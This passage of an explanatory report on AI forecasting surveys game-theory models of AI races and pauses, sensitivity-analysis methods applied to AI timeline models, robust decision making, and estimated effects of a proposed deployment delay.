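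In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, close races are safer when luck matters more, which corresponds to a lower *m*. Their payoffs imply that two evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities will each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, that is 0.5 if *m* is 4 and 0.1 if *m* is 20, whereas Armstrong's model gives zero. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, full information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development, when it is unclear what will work, and that secrecy may be better near the end. By this reasoning, a report such as METR's on Anthropic could calm a rival that is far behind but alarm one that is close.

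They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built quickly because it thought it was behind. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. The example shows that a false belief about capability can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

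Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model in which a wider gap between competitors lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up before it uses a risky technology. The danger also rises if the loser's own tests can cause a disaster, because each state then bears the full burden of its caution while its rival gets part of the benefit.

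### Evolutionary models and the distance to the goal

Competitors may imitate whatever seems to work instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. A race takes *W* rounds, each of which pays a small income, and ends with a large prize. Unsafe developers don't pay for precautions and move *v* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. Developers can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the rival's previous move.

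When the goal is close, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two safe developers can each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones also split it, and they get it *v* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are therefore better off safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. Imitation favours safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent:

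| Probability of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What imitation leads to | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Beneficial |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

When the goal is far away, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe strategies spread without intervention. The chance of being caught then affects behaviour more than speed does. Han and colleagues find that if setbacks are fairly unlikely, developers can be too cautious and would be better off if encouraged to take risks. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how far off the goal is, which timeline forecasts try to estimate. A later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), adds that unconditional penalties can suppress beneficial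 innovation in a short race.

These conclusions are based only on the developers' welfare. In the main model, a setback hurts only the unsafe developer, and in an extension it also hurts the others in the race. A 30 percent chance of disaster may be worth taking for a company that can lose only its own investment, but not for a public that shares the damage. Including the public would lower the risk at which regulation becomes worthwhile, and more competitors would widen the range of risks in which regulation is needed.

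*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar game on people. Participants played in pairs and chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

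The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the opponent's last move was the most robust predictor. In one regression, an unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.9. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the effect's statistical significance depended on the details of the regression. If companies behave like these players, forecasters should pay more attention to a rival's last move than to estimates of the danger. Companies may well behave differently, because the players were not responsible for a company and could not cause a disaster for anyone else.

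### When a pause is stable

Recent models of rival states often offer only two choices, racing and pausing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing. They value a safe win at 1 and allow the cost of a catastrophe, *C*, to be higher than that. Here is a simplified version for two equally capable states. A state that races always beats one that pauses, two states that make the same choice have equal chances, and the loser gets nothing. The table shows one state's expected payoff:

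| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If *C* is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better to race whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both paused. If *C* is above 2.33, each state does better to do what its rival does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds a similar shift when the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

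Roussel and colleagues also let competitors differ in capability, which adds a case where only the front-runner pauses. The front-runner fears a catastrophe and expects to win even if it pauses, while the laggard continues because it sees a chance to overtake.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone once a race is under way. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, both entries include the same expected loss from catastrophe, −0.15*C*, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors deploy despite a negative expected value, and finds that this region gets larger as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

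The cancellation holds only if one competitor's restraint does not reduce the total risk. Suppose the risk is 15 percent if one state races and 20 percent if both do. Against a racing rival, pausing is still worth −0.15*C*, but racing is now worth 0.4 − 0.2*C*, so pausing is better once *C* is above 8. Tan also takes the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race begins. To apply either model to AI companies, a forecaster has to judge whether the companies can still influence one another's decisions to race.

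The same table shows how much trust a pause requires. If *C* is 5, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 52 percent likely to pause too. If *C* is 20, 14 percent is enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that even far from perfect verification could make cooperation possible. However, both states have to see the danger in the same way. If one believes that *C* is 1, it will race whatever its rival does, and the rival's best response is usually to race too.

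### Watching a rival over time

In the models so far, each competitor chooses a strategy once or follows a simple rule, but real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and change their minds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with a public exchange from January 2026. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If Hassabis meant it, his answer fits the trust game better than the prisoner's dilemma.

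In one model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and the leader's progress creates the risk. Suppose that another month of progress would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent chance of ending them. The firm would rather stop if its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the risk outweighs the added profit. If they find out slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops.

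Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster. At intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. Better monitoring can make things worse here at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety research advances half as fast. The firms are then better off keeping pace with safety research if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year. In equilibrium, the firms race at low risk, may race or keep pace at intermediate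 risk, and do not race at high risk. Faster safety research helps, but firms may still race even when it is almost as fast as capability research.

They also consider firms that hide new capabilities until deployment. The longer firms hide them, the harder restraint is to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information usually increased the danger, because teams choose only once and can use information only to decide how much to gamble. Firms that can respond to each other over time can also use information to reward restraint. Internal deployment is therefore a particular problem for agreements to slow down, since rivals can't respond to progress they can't see.

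### More companies, sabotage and verification

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Mergers and limits on resources can therefore each help in some markets.

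States can also use force to stop a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back because its rivals could sabotage a threatening AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing, so better cybersecurity could undermine it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

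A state might also attack because it fears how a rival would use a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game in which the leading state tries to show beforehand that it would not use such an advantage to violate a second state's sovereignty. The signal matters because the second state must decide whether to attack before it knows what kind of rival it faces.

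Verification changes what a state can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning. By this standard, verification alone may not be enough, because a state that has kept its computing power can restart the race suddenly and gain a head start even if inspectors detect the violation.

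### Testing the shared assumptions

Most of these models assume that one competitor wins everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this focus, noting that companies could also share safety tests or very large profits. Even in role-played races, players sometimes reach the goal together. This winner-takes-all assumption strongly affects the results. If the loser in the race-or-pause table kept half the value of a safe win instead of nothing, a mutual pause would become stable at a *C* of 0.67 instead of 2.33. Tan also finds that sharing the prize could remove the suicide region.

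The models also need values for enmity and for the harm a catastrophe would do, neither of which anyone can observe directly. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters, expert statements and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. Public opinion can influence governments, but it doesn't show how much risk a president or chief executive would accept to stay ahead. Competitors may also differ in how much they worry about disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that worries less leads a more careful rival to cut precautions.

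Finally, many of the models represent safety as a single variable, and increasing it always slows a team down. Real precautions affect a race in different ways. Delaying a training run reduces a company's lead. Delaying a public release may mainly reduce its revenue if internal deployment continues. Better security may slow its staff slightly but also make its work harder for rivals to steal, so it could extend the lead. A company under competitive pressure might therefore spend more on security but spend less time testing models before using them internally, and a forecast of its overall "safety level" would miss both changes.

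## Sensitivity analysis of unknown parameters

Growth models and game-theory models both need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how quickly software improvements get harder to find or how much one developer would mind losing to another. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when those inputs change. This shows which of the unknown numbers matter and which a forecaster can safely guess, but it doesn't provide their values.

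### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, the analyst runs the model with baseline inputs, changes one input, runs it again and records the difference. The analyst then restores that input before changing the next. A model with 33 inputs needs only 67 runs to test a low and a high value of each.

The low and high values for each input have to come from evidence. *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), warns that varying inputs by a subjective percentage isn't a valid sensitivity analysis. A change of 10 percent tests very little if published estimates of an input differ by a factor of ten.

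Even with good values, this method can miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Suppose a front-runner has a 12-month lead, which falls to four months if its rival both steals the weights of its best model and has enough computing power to use them. In this simple example, neither condition has any effect by itself:

| Rival steals the weights | Rival has enough computing power | Lead |
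|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12 months |
| Yes | No | 12 months |
| No | Yes | 12 months |
| Yes | Yes | 4 months |

An analyst who starts from the first row and changes one input at a time finds that neither affects the forecast, and may drop both from the model. The same analyst starting from the last row would find that changing either input shifts the forecast by eight months.

### Monte Carlo simulation

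A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once, drawing each from its probability distribution in every run. If theft and sufficient computing power each have a 50 percent chance and are independent, about a quarter of the runs give a four-month lead, a danger that the first method missed. The average lead is ten months.

Treating unknown parameters as independent is a strong assumption. The AI Futures Project instead links how quickly AI improves at coding to how quickly it improves at research taste. In 17 percent of its December 2025 simulations, each doubling of the research speed-up took less than about 70 percent as long as the one before. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the share was 35 percent. If this link is right, a planner worried about early arrival should expect a faster takeoff than the overall results suggest. Kokotajlo was unsure about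 the link and thought takeoff might also be extremely fast if it came late, because developers would have accumulated so much computing power by then.

The average of the runs can also be meaningless. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies equations in which AI progress becomes infinite at a finite date if a growth exponent ε is above zero. In the simplest version, the wait until that date is 1/(ε*g*), where *g* is the current growth rate. The paper's illustrative values, 0.39 for ε and 15.4 percent a month for *g*, give about 17 months. If ε is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.78, the median wait is still 17 months, but 5 percent of runs take more than ten times as long and 0.5 percent more than a hundred times. These rare long waits make the average infinite. In a simulation, the average would keep drifting upwards as the analyst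 added runs, so the median is the better figure to report.

### Sobol indices

Monte Carlo results show how uncertain a forecast is, but not which inputs are responsible. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the result among the inputs. Each input has two indices:

First-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Total-effect index: Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

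Here Y is the result, Xᵢ is one input and X₋ᵢ is all the others. The first-order index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned only the value of Xᵢ. The total-effect index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the values of all the other inputs.

In the weight-theft example, the variance of the lead is 12. An analyst expects a lead of eight months after learning that the rival will steal the weights, and 12 months after learning that it won't. The variance of those two expectations is 4, so the first-order index of theft is 4/12, or one-third. The index for computing power is also one-third. Learning about computing power alone leaves two-thirds of the variance, so the total effect of theft is two-thirds. The difference between theft's total effect and its first-order index is the interaction that one-at-a-time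 analysis missed.

To estimate a first-order index, the analyst runs the model twice with the same value of one input and fresh draws of the rest. The index is higher when the two results are more alike across many pairs of runs. To estimate the total effect, the analyst redraws only that input and keeps the rest fixed. A standard design needs *N*(*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, where *N* is the number of draws in each sample. With 10,000 draws, that is 100,000 runs for a model with eight inputs and 350,000 for one with 33.

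Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies Sobol indices to AI research. The question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more computing power or human researchers. In the model, this requires two kinds of progress. AI has to take over more research tasks (capability), and it has to do more work on those tasks with the same computing power (efficiency). Both of these returns must be above 1:

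Efficiency returns = *g*ᵥ / *g*ᵣ

Capability returns = *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ / ((1 − σ) × *g*ᵣ)

| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*ᵥ, growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.45 |
| *g*ᵣ, growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 0.11 |
| *k*, how quickly the amount of research work falls as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| σ, how easily output on one task replaces output on another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
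| *s*, software's share of the growth in time horizons | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.01 |
| *g*ₕ, growth in time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0.00 |

The growth rates are yearly and logarithmic, so 0.92 means that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether they hold, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The total effect of efficiency growth is therefore 0.76, which exceeds 0.45 because efficiency growth interacts with the other inputs. For example, fast efficiency growth is not enough if staff numbers have grown even faster or if the capability condition fails.

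Growth in time horizons has a sensitivity index of almost zero, although other forecasters watch it more closely than anything else. The index is low because the input's range is narrow and the capability condition held in 85 percent of draws anyway. The same input could matter a great deal in another model or for another question.

With so many draws, random error in the 49 percent is only about a tenth of a percentage point. But the figure depends on the parameter ranges, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The capability returns are 3.45 at the baseline values, but their median in the simulation is 2.01, mostly because the ranges for *k* and σ extend much further below their baselines than above them.

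Sobol indices also become unreliable when inputs are correlated. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI models, reports a first-order index of 0.69 for one metric and a total effect of 0.48. With independent inputs, the total effect can't be smaller than the first-order effect, because it includes the first-order effect.

### What moves the date of 99 percent automation

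Kwa's analysis of his eight-parameter model for METR is a compromise between these methods. He fixes one parameter at a series of values, draws the others from their distributions, and plots the median date at which AI automates 99 percent of AI research. Two parameters move the overall median of 2032 most:

| Parameter | Range | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|---|
| β, how quickly software improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 | 2034 at a β of 0.9 |
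| 1/v, how slowly better AI leads to more automation | 1.5 to 4.2 | Reaches 2036 only above 3.6 |
| Labour's share of the returns to research inputs | 12% to 35% | Modest |
| Combined returns to labour and computing power | 0.8 to 1 | Modest |
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | Modest |

At a 1/v of 3.6, effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50 to 73 percent. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. That combination is rare in his model. If each distribution peaks in the middle of its range, 1/v is above 3.6 in about 10 percent of draws and β is above 0.9 in about 4 percent. Because Kwa draws them independently, both happen in only about one draw in 250. If AI research turned out to be harder than expected, both could be high for that reason, and late dates would be more common.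 Kwa also notes that his METR colleague David Rein would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which would raise the share of draws above 3.6 to about 16 percent.

Labour's share has little effect on how fast research output grows, because labour and computing power both grow quickly. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. Staff numbers double and automation leaves fewer tasks for people to do, so the labour available for each remaining task grows about 4.3-fold. Research output then grows about 2.5-fold a year with a labour share of 12 percent, and about 2.8-fold with a share of 35 percent.

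The labour share would matter much more if a government froze computing power. A tenfold increase in labour would then raise research output 1.3-fold at the lowest labour share in the range and 2.1-fold at the highest. An analyst who fixed the labour share because it hardly affects the forecast date would get misleading answers about such a freeze.

A sensitivity analysis also can't show how much something matters if it holds that thing constant. Kwa varies the parameters but uses a single future path each for staff and computing power. He makes an exception for the case this leaves out, in which AI progress "hits a wall": growth in staff and computing power slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend resources. In Tadepalli's baseline, software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and computing power for the rest.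 If computing power stopped growing and software kept its pace, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 285.

### From 2028 to 2049

Changing the "doubling difficulty growth factor" can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. The parameter's influence was one reason Kwa built the smaller model for METR.

The factor is the progress needed for one doubling of the time horizon divided by the progress needed for the previous doubling. At a factor of 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress. At 0.9, each takes 10 percent less than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. At 1.1, each takes 10 percent more.

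A simplified version in calendar time shows why the factor has so much influence. If the first doubling takes *d* months and the factor is *q*, then *n* doublings take *d*(1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − *q*) months, or *nd* if *q* is 1. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, with a first doubling of four months:

| Factor | Time to a one-year horizon (7 doublings) | Time to a 130-year horizon (14 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
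| 0.9 | 21 months | 31 months |
| 1 | 28 months | 56 months |
| 1.1 | 38 months | 112 months |

The factor makes a difference of 17 months for the nearer target and almost seven years for the farther one, so its effect depends on another unknown, the horizon an AC requires. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's December update that he didn't know whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. Late dates also move even later in the full model, where growth in computing power and staff eventually slows.

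A factor below 1 has theoretical support. The AI Futures Project expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. The data are less clear. Horizons grew faster from 2024, as they would with a factor below 1, but companies were also rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Kokotajlo leaned towards reinforcement learning as the explanation because scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster. He expected the boost to fade once reinforcement learning took up most of the training budget.

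In response, Kwa removed time horizons from the model and estimated automation more directly. This eliminates the troublesome parameter but moves the uncertainty into v, which is also a guess.

### Choosing the equations

So far the equations have stayed fixed while the parameter values changed. Structural sensitivity is how much a result depends on the equations themselves. It can be larger than the effect of any parameter, and it is harder to measure because nobody can list every reasonable equation. Analysts usually build two or more versions of a model and compare them.

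One structural choice is whether AI can ever automate all of a kind of work. In Kwa's model, automation can approach 100 percent but never reach it, while in the AI Futures Model the curve for coding has a default ceiling of 105 percent, so full automation is possible. Kwa calls the ceiling somewhat arbitrary, but it has a large effect. If the two models used the same curve apart from the ceiling, Kwa's would be at 95.2 percent when the other reached full automation. People would then have 21 times as much labour for each remaining task in Kwa's model, while the gain in the other would be unlimited.

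Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation either, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. The model leaves out AI with better research taste than any human, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. It also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could stop this acceleration.

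Modellers also disagree about how labour and computing power combine. Kwa uses a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies them. The AI Futures Model uses a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve:

Cobb–Douglas: R = L^*a* × C^(1 − *a*)

CES: R = [*a*L^ρ + (1 − *a*)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is labour, C is computing power and *a* is labour's weight. The AI Futures Project's median for ρ is −0.15, and at a ρ of 0 the two functions are the same. With an *a* of 0.25 and no change in computing power, more labour has these effects:

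| Increase in labour | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Output, CES |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 100-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.8-fold |

This supports Kwa's argument that the choice of function hardly affects his dates, since the ratio of labour to computing power changes at most 100-fold in his simulations. But that argument depends on his other structural choice, because if AI can automate coding completely, the ratio has no upper limit and the choice of function determines how far research can speed up.

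Some structural assumptions are easy to overlook. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. With the same average growth rate, AI software takes an average of about four months to become at least twice as good if every improvement is 1 percent, and 15 months if every improvement is tenfold. In a related model, a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect is enough to prevent progress from becoming infinite at a finite date.

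Forecasters sometimes adjust for structural errors they can't identify. In December 2025, Lifland set his median for an AC about a year and a half after the model's result of late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. He had done the same with the model behind AI 2027 and thought the adjustment had improved his forecast. Kokotajlo left his median unchanged and widened the range in both directions. By November 2026, both men expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. If they are right, Lifland's adjustment made his forecast worse, and did more harm than Kokotajlo's wider range.

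### When models agree

Several models that give similar dates look like strong evidence, but only if they would make different mistakes. Suppose each model's forecast has a typical error of four years, and the errors of any two models have a correlation *c*. The typical error of the average of *n* models is

4 × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

Averaging ten models reduces the error to 1.3 years if their errors are independent, but only to 3.6 years if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, adding a hundred more models would hardly reduce the error further.

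Models of AI research share much of their structure and inputs. Kwa took most of his structure from the AI Futures Model, approximated its projection of computing power after 2030, and based his parameter ranges on other timeline models and on asking around. He observes that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". This suggests that many of its 33 parameters have little effect on the forecast date, but it isn't independent evidence for the assumptions he kept. Tadepalli's model differs more, but it takes its baseline for σ from GATE and its horizon data from METR.

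Many of these models are also based on the same economic equation, which measures research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the leading researcher who developed OpenAI's original GPT models. If that implication is false, models that count AI labour this way could all overestimate what many copies of a mediocre AI can do.

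Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Those methods differ more than two versions of one growth model do, though survey respondents and traders can read the models and may be influenced by them. The review also calls for institutions independent of AI companies to check influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes.

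### Finding policies that work in many futures

If the probabilities are too uncertain to use, a planner can look for a policy that works acceptably across many futures. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for this purpose. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle in which participants first set out the goals, the possible policies and the uncertainties. Analysts then run each policy through many simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. The participants use those conditions to improve the policies or weigh the trade-offs, and repeat the cycle until they settle on a policy.

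The choice depends on what counts as robust. Suppose the front-runner in the earlier example could overhaul its security, which would prevent the theft but slow its research enough to shorten its lead by five months.

| Policy | Lead if theft and computing power coincide | Lead in the other three futures | Worst lead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overhaul | 4 months | 12 months | 4 months | 3 months |
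| Overhaul | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months | 5 months |

The max-min rule picks the policy with the best worst case, which is the overhaul. The min-max regret rule compares each policy with the best one for each future and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest, so it rejects the overhaul. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of combined climate and economic models, says the max-min rule is often too conservative. Neither rule needs probabilities, but both need someone to decide which futures to include, and a single extreme future can determine which policy is picked.

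Scenario discovery finds the conditions under which a policy fails. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes a common version. Analysts first choose futures by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal intervals and samples every interval. They then run the model and apply the patient rule induction method (PRIM) to the results. PRIM starts with a box containing every run and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures inside the box. The result is a short description of the failure conditions, such as efficiency growth below one threshold and staff growth above another.

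Two measures show how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. If failure means a lead of under six months without the overhaul, the box "the rival steals the weights" has 100 percent coverage but only 50 percent density. Adding "and has enough computing power" raises the density to 100 percent. In Tadepalli's published results, efficiency returns were below 1 in 44 percent of draws, and no explosion occurred in 51 percent. The rule "efficiency returns below 1" therefore covers 86 percent of the draws without an explosion, with 100 percent density.

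Few applications to AI have been published, and the main examples concern the economy rather than a race between developers. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tests 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures. All the best packages strongly encourage improvements to processes that are already automated. Whether governments should also encourage new automation depends mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. The faster the growth a government wants, the fewer combinations of technology and policy achieve it.

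*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates an economy that limits AI to tools and one that allows autonomous agents. The economy with agents grows faster by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year, and a few simulations with enormous gains raise the mean to 3.8 points. Regression trees, which split the runs into groups much as scenario discovery does, identify the most important inputs as the number of agents a given amount of computing power supports and the share of investment that goes into computing power. The simulations assume that developers have solved AI safety, so they can't show when allowing agents would end badly.

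Other work proposes the method without applying it. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests combining robust decision making with plans that adapt to political change. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends the method for choosing what governments should prepare, with priority for measures that are useful in many futures or give low-cost protection against the worst ones. It also recommends that governments review their plans when conditions cross agreed thresholds. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such thresholds: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

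### Deciding what to measure next

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something first. In symbols, it is

E[max over policies of U] − max over policies of E[U]

where U is the value of the outcome. In the first term the decision-maker learns the facts and then chooses, and in the second the choice comes first.

A parameter with a high Sobol index may not be worth measuring. The front-runner's expected lead is ten months without the overhaul and seven with it, so it skips the overhaul. Even if it learned that its rival has enough computing power, its expected lead without the overhaul would be eight months, which is still more than seven. Information about the rival's computing power is therefore worth nothing to this decision, despite a first-order index of one-third. Information about theft alone is also worth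 nothing. Learning about both would let the front-runner carry out the overhaul only in the one future in four where it helps. The overhaul adds three months there, so knowing both is worth 0.75 months of lead.

Tadepalli mainly recommends measuring efficiency growth in frontier models, since it accounts for the most uncertainty and published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The value of this measurement depends on who would use it. In the model, a regulator could prevent an explosion by keeping efficiency returns at or below 1. This would mean lowering them by about 6 percent from the baseline, or by 60 percent from 2.52, the top of the 95 percent interval, so the regulator would need to know which value is closer to the truth. A company that intends to go as fast as it can might not change its plans either way.

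For his model, Kwa wants better estimates of how much research AI has automated and how quickly that share rises as AI improves. He suggests randomised trials of uplift, judging records of coding agents' real work, giving older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones, and counting how many tasks companies automate each year. Some of these data already exist inside companies. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the totals, so outsiders can't use the ratings to estimate how quickly the remaining human work is disappearing.

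## Forecasting the effect of a deployment delay

Forecasters can use a growth model to estimate the effect of a proposed rule, and a good one to try is the rule Amodei (2026) proposed on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and he proposed making this wait a legal requirement that a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a voluntary experiment. Amodei also disclosed that the company had moved its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

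Two sets of estimates appeared within two days. Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate how a deployment delay would affect the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence.

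| Wait before using each new model | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. His figures are medians of wide distributions. He assumed that the long wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of models and probably share its errors.

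A modeller can estimate the effect of a delay in weeks, even though the AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved by years, by running each simulation with and without the delay and comparing the dates. An error that moves both dates equally doesn't affect the difference, but an error about how much research speeds up with better AI does, because that speedup determines how far the delay pushes back the date.

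### Why a wait can cost more than its own length

Researchers don't stop work during a wait. They continue with the best model they are already allowed to use, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind the new one. If the new model would make research twice as fast as the old one does, a month with the old model achieves what the new one would achieve in half a month. The wait therefore costs half a month:

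delay from one wait = length of wait × (1 − speed with old model ÷ speed with new model)

Suppose each new model takes as much research as people could do in 12 months without AI. The current model makes research twice as fast, and each successor doubles the speed again. The developer waits one month before using each new model:

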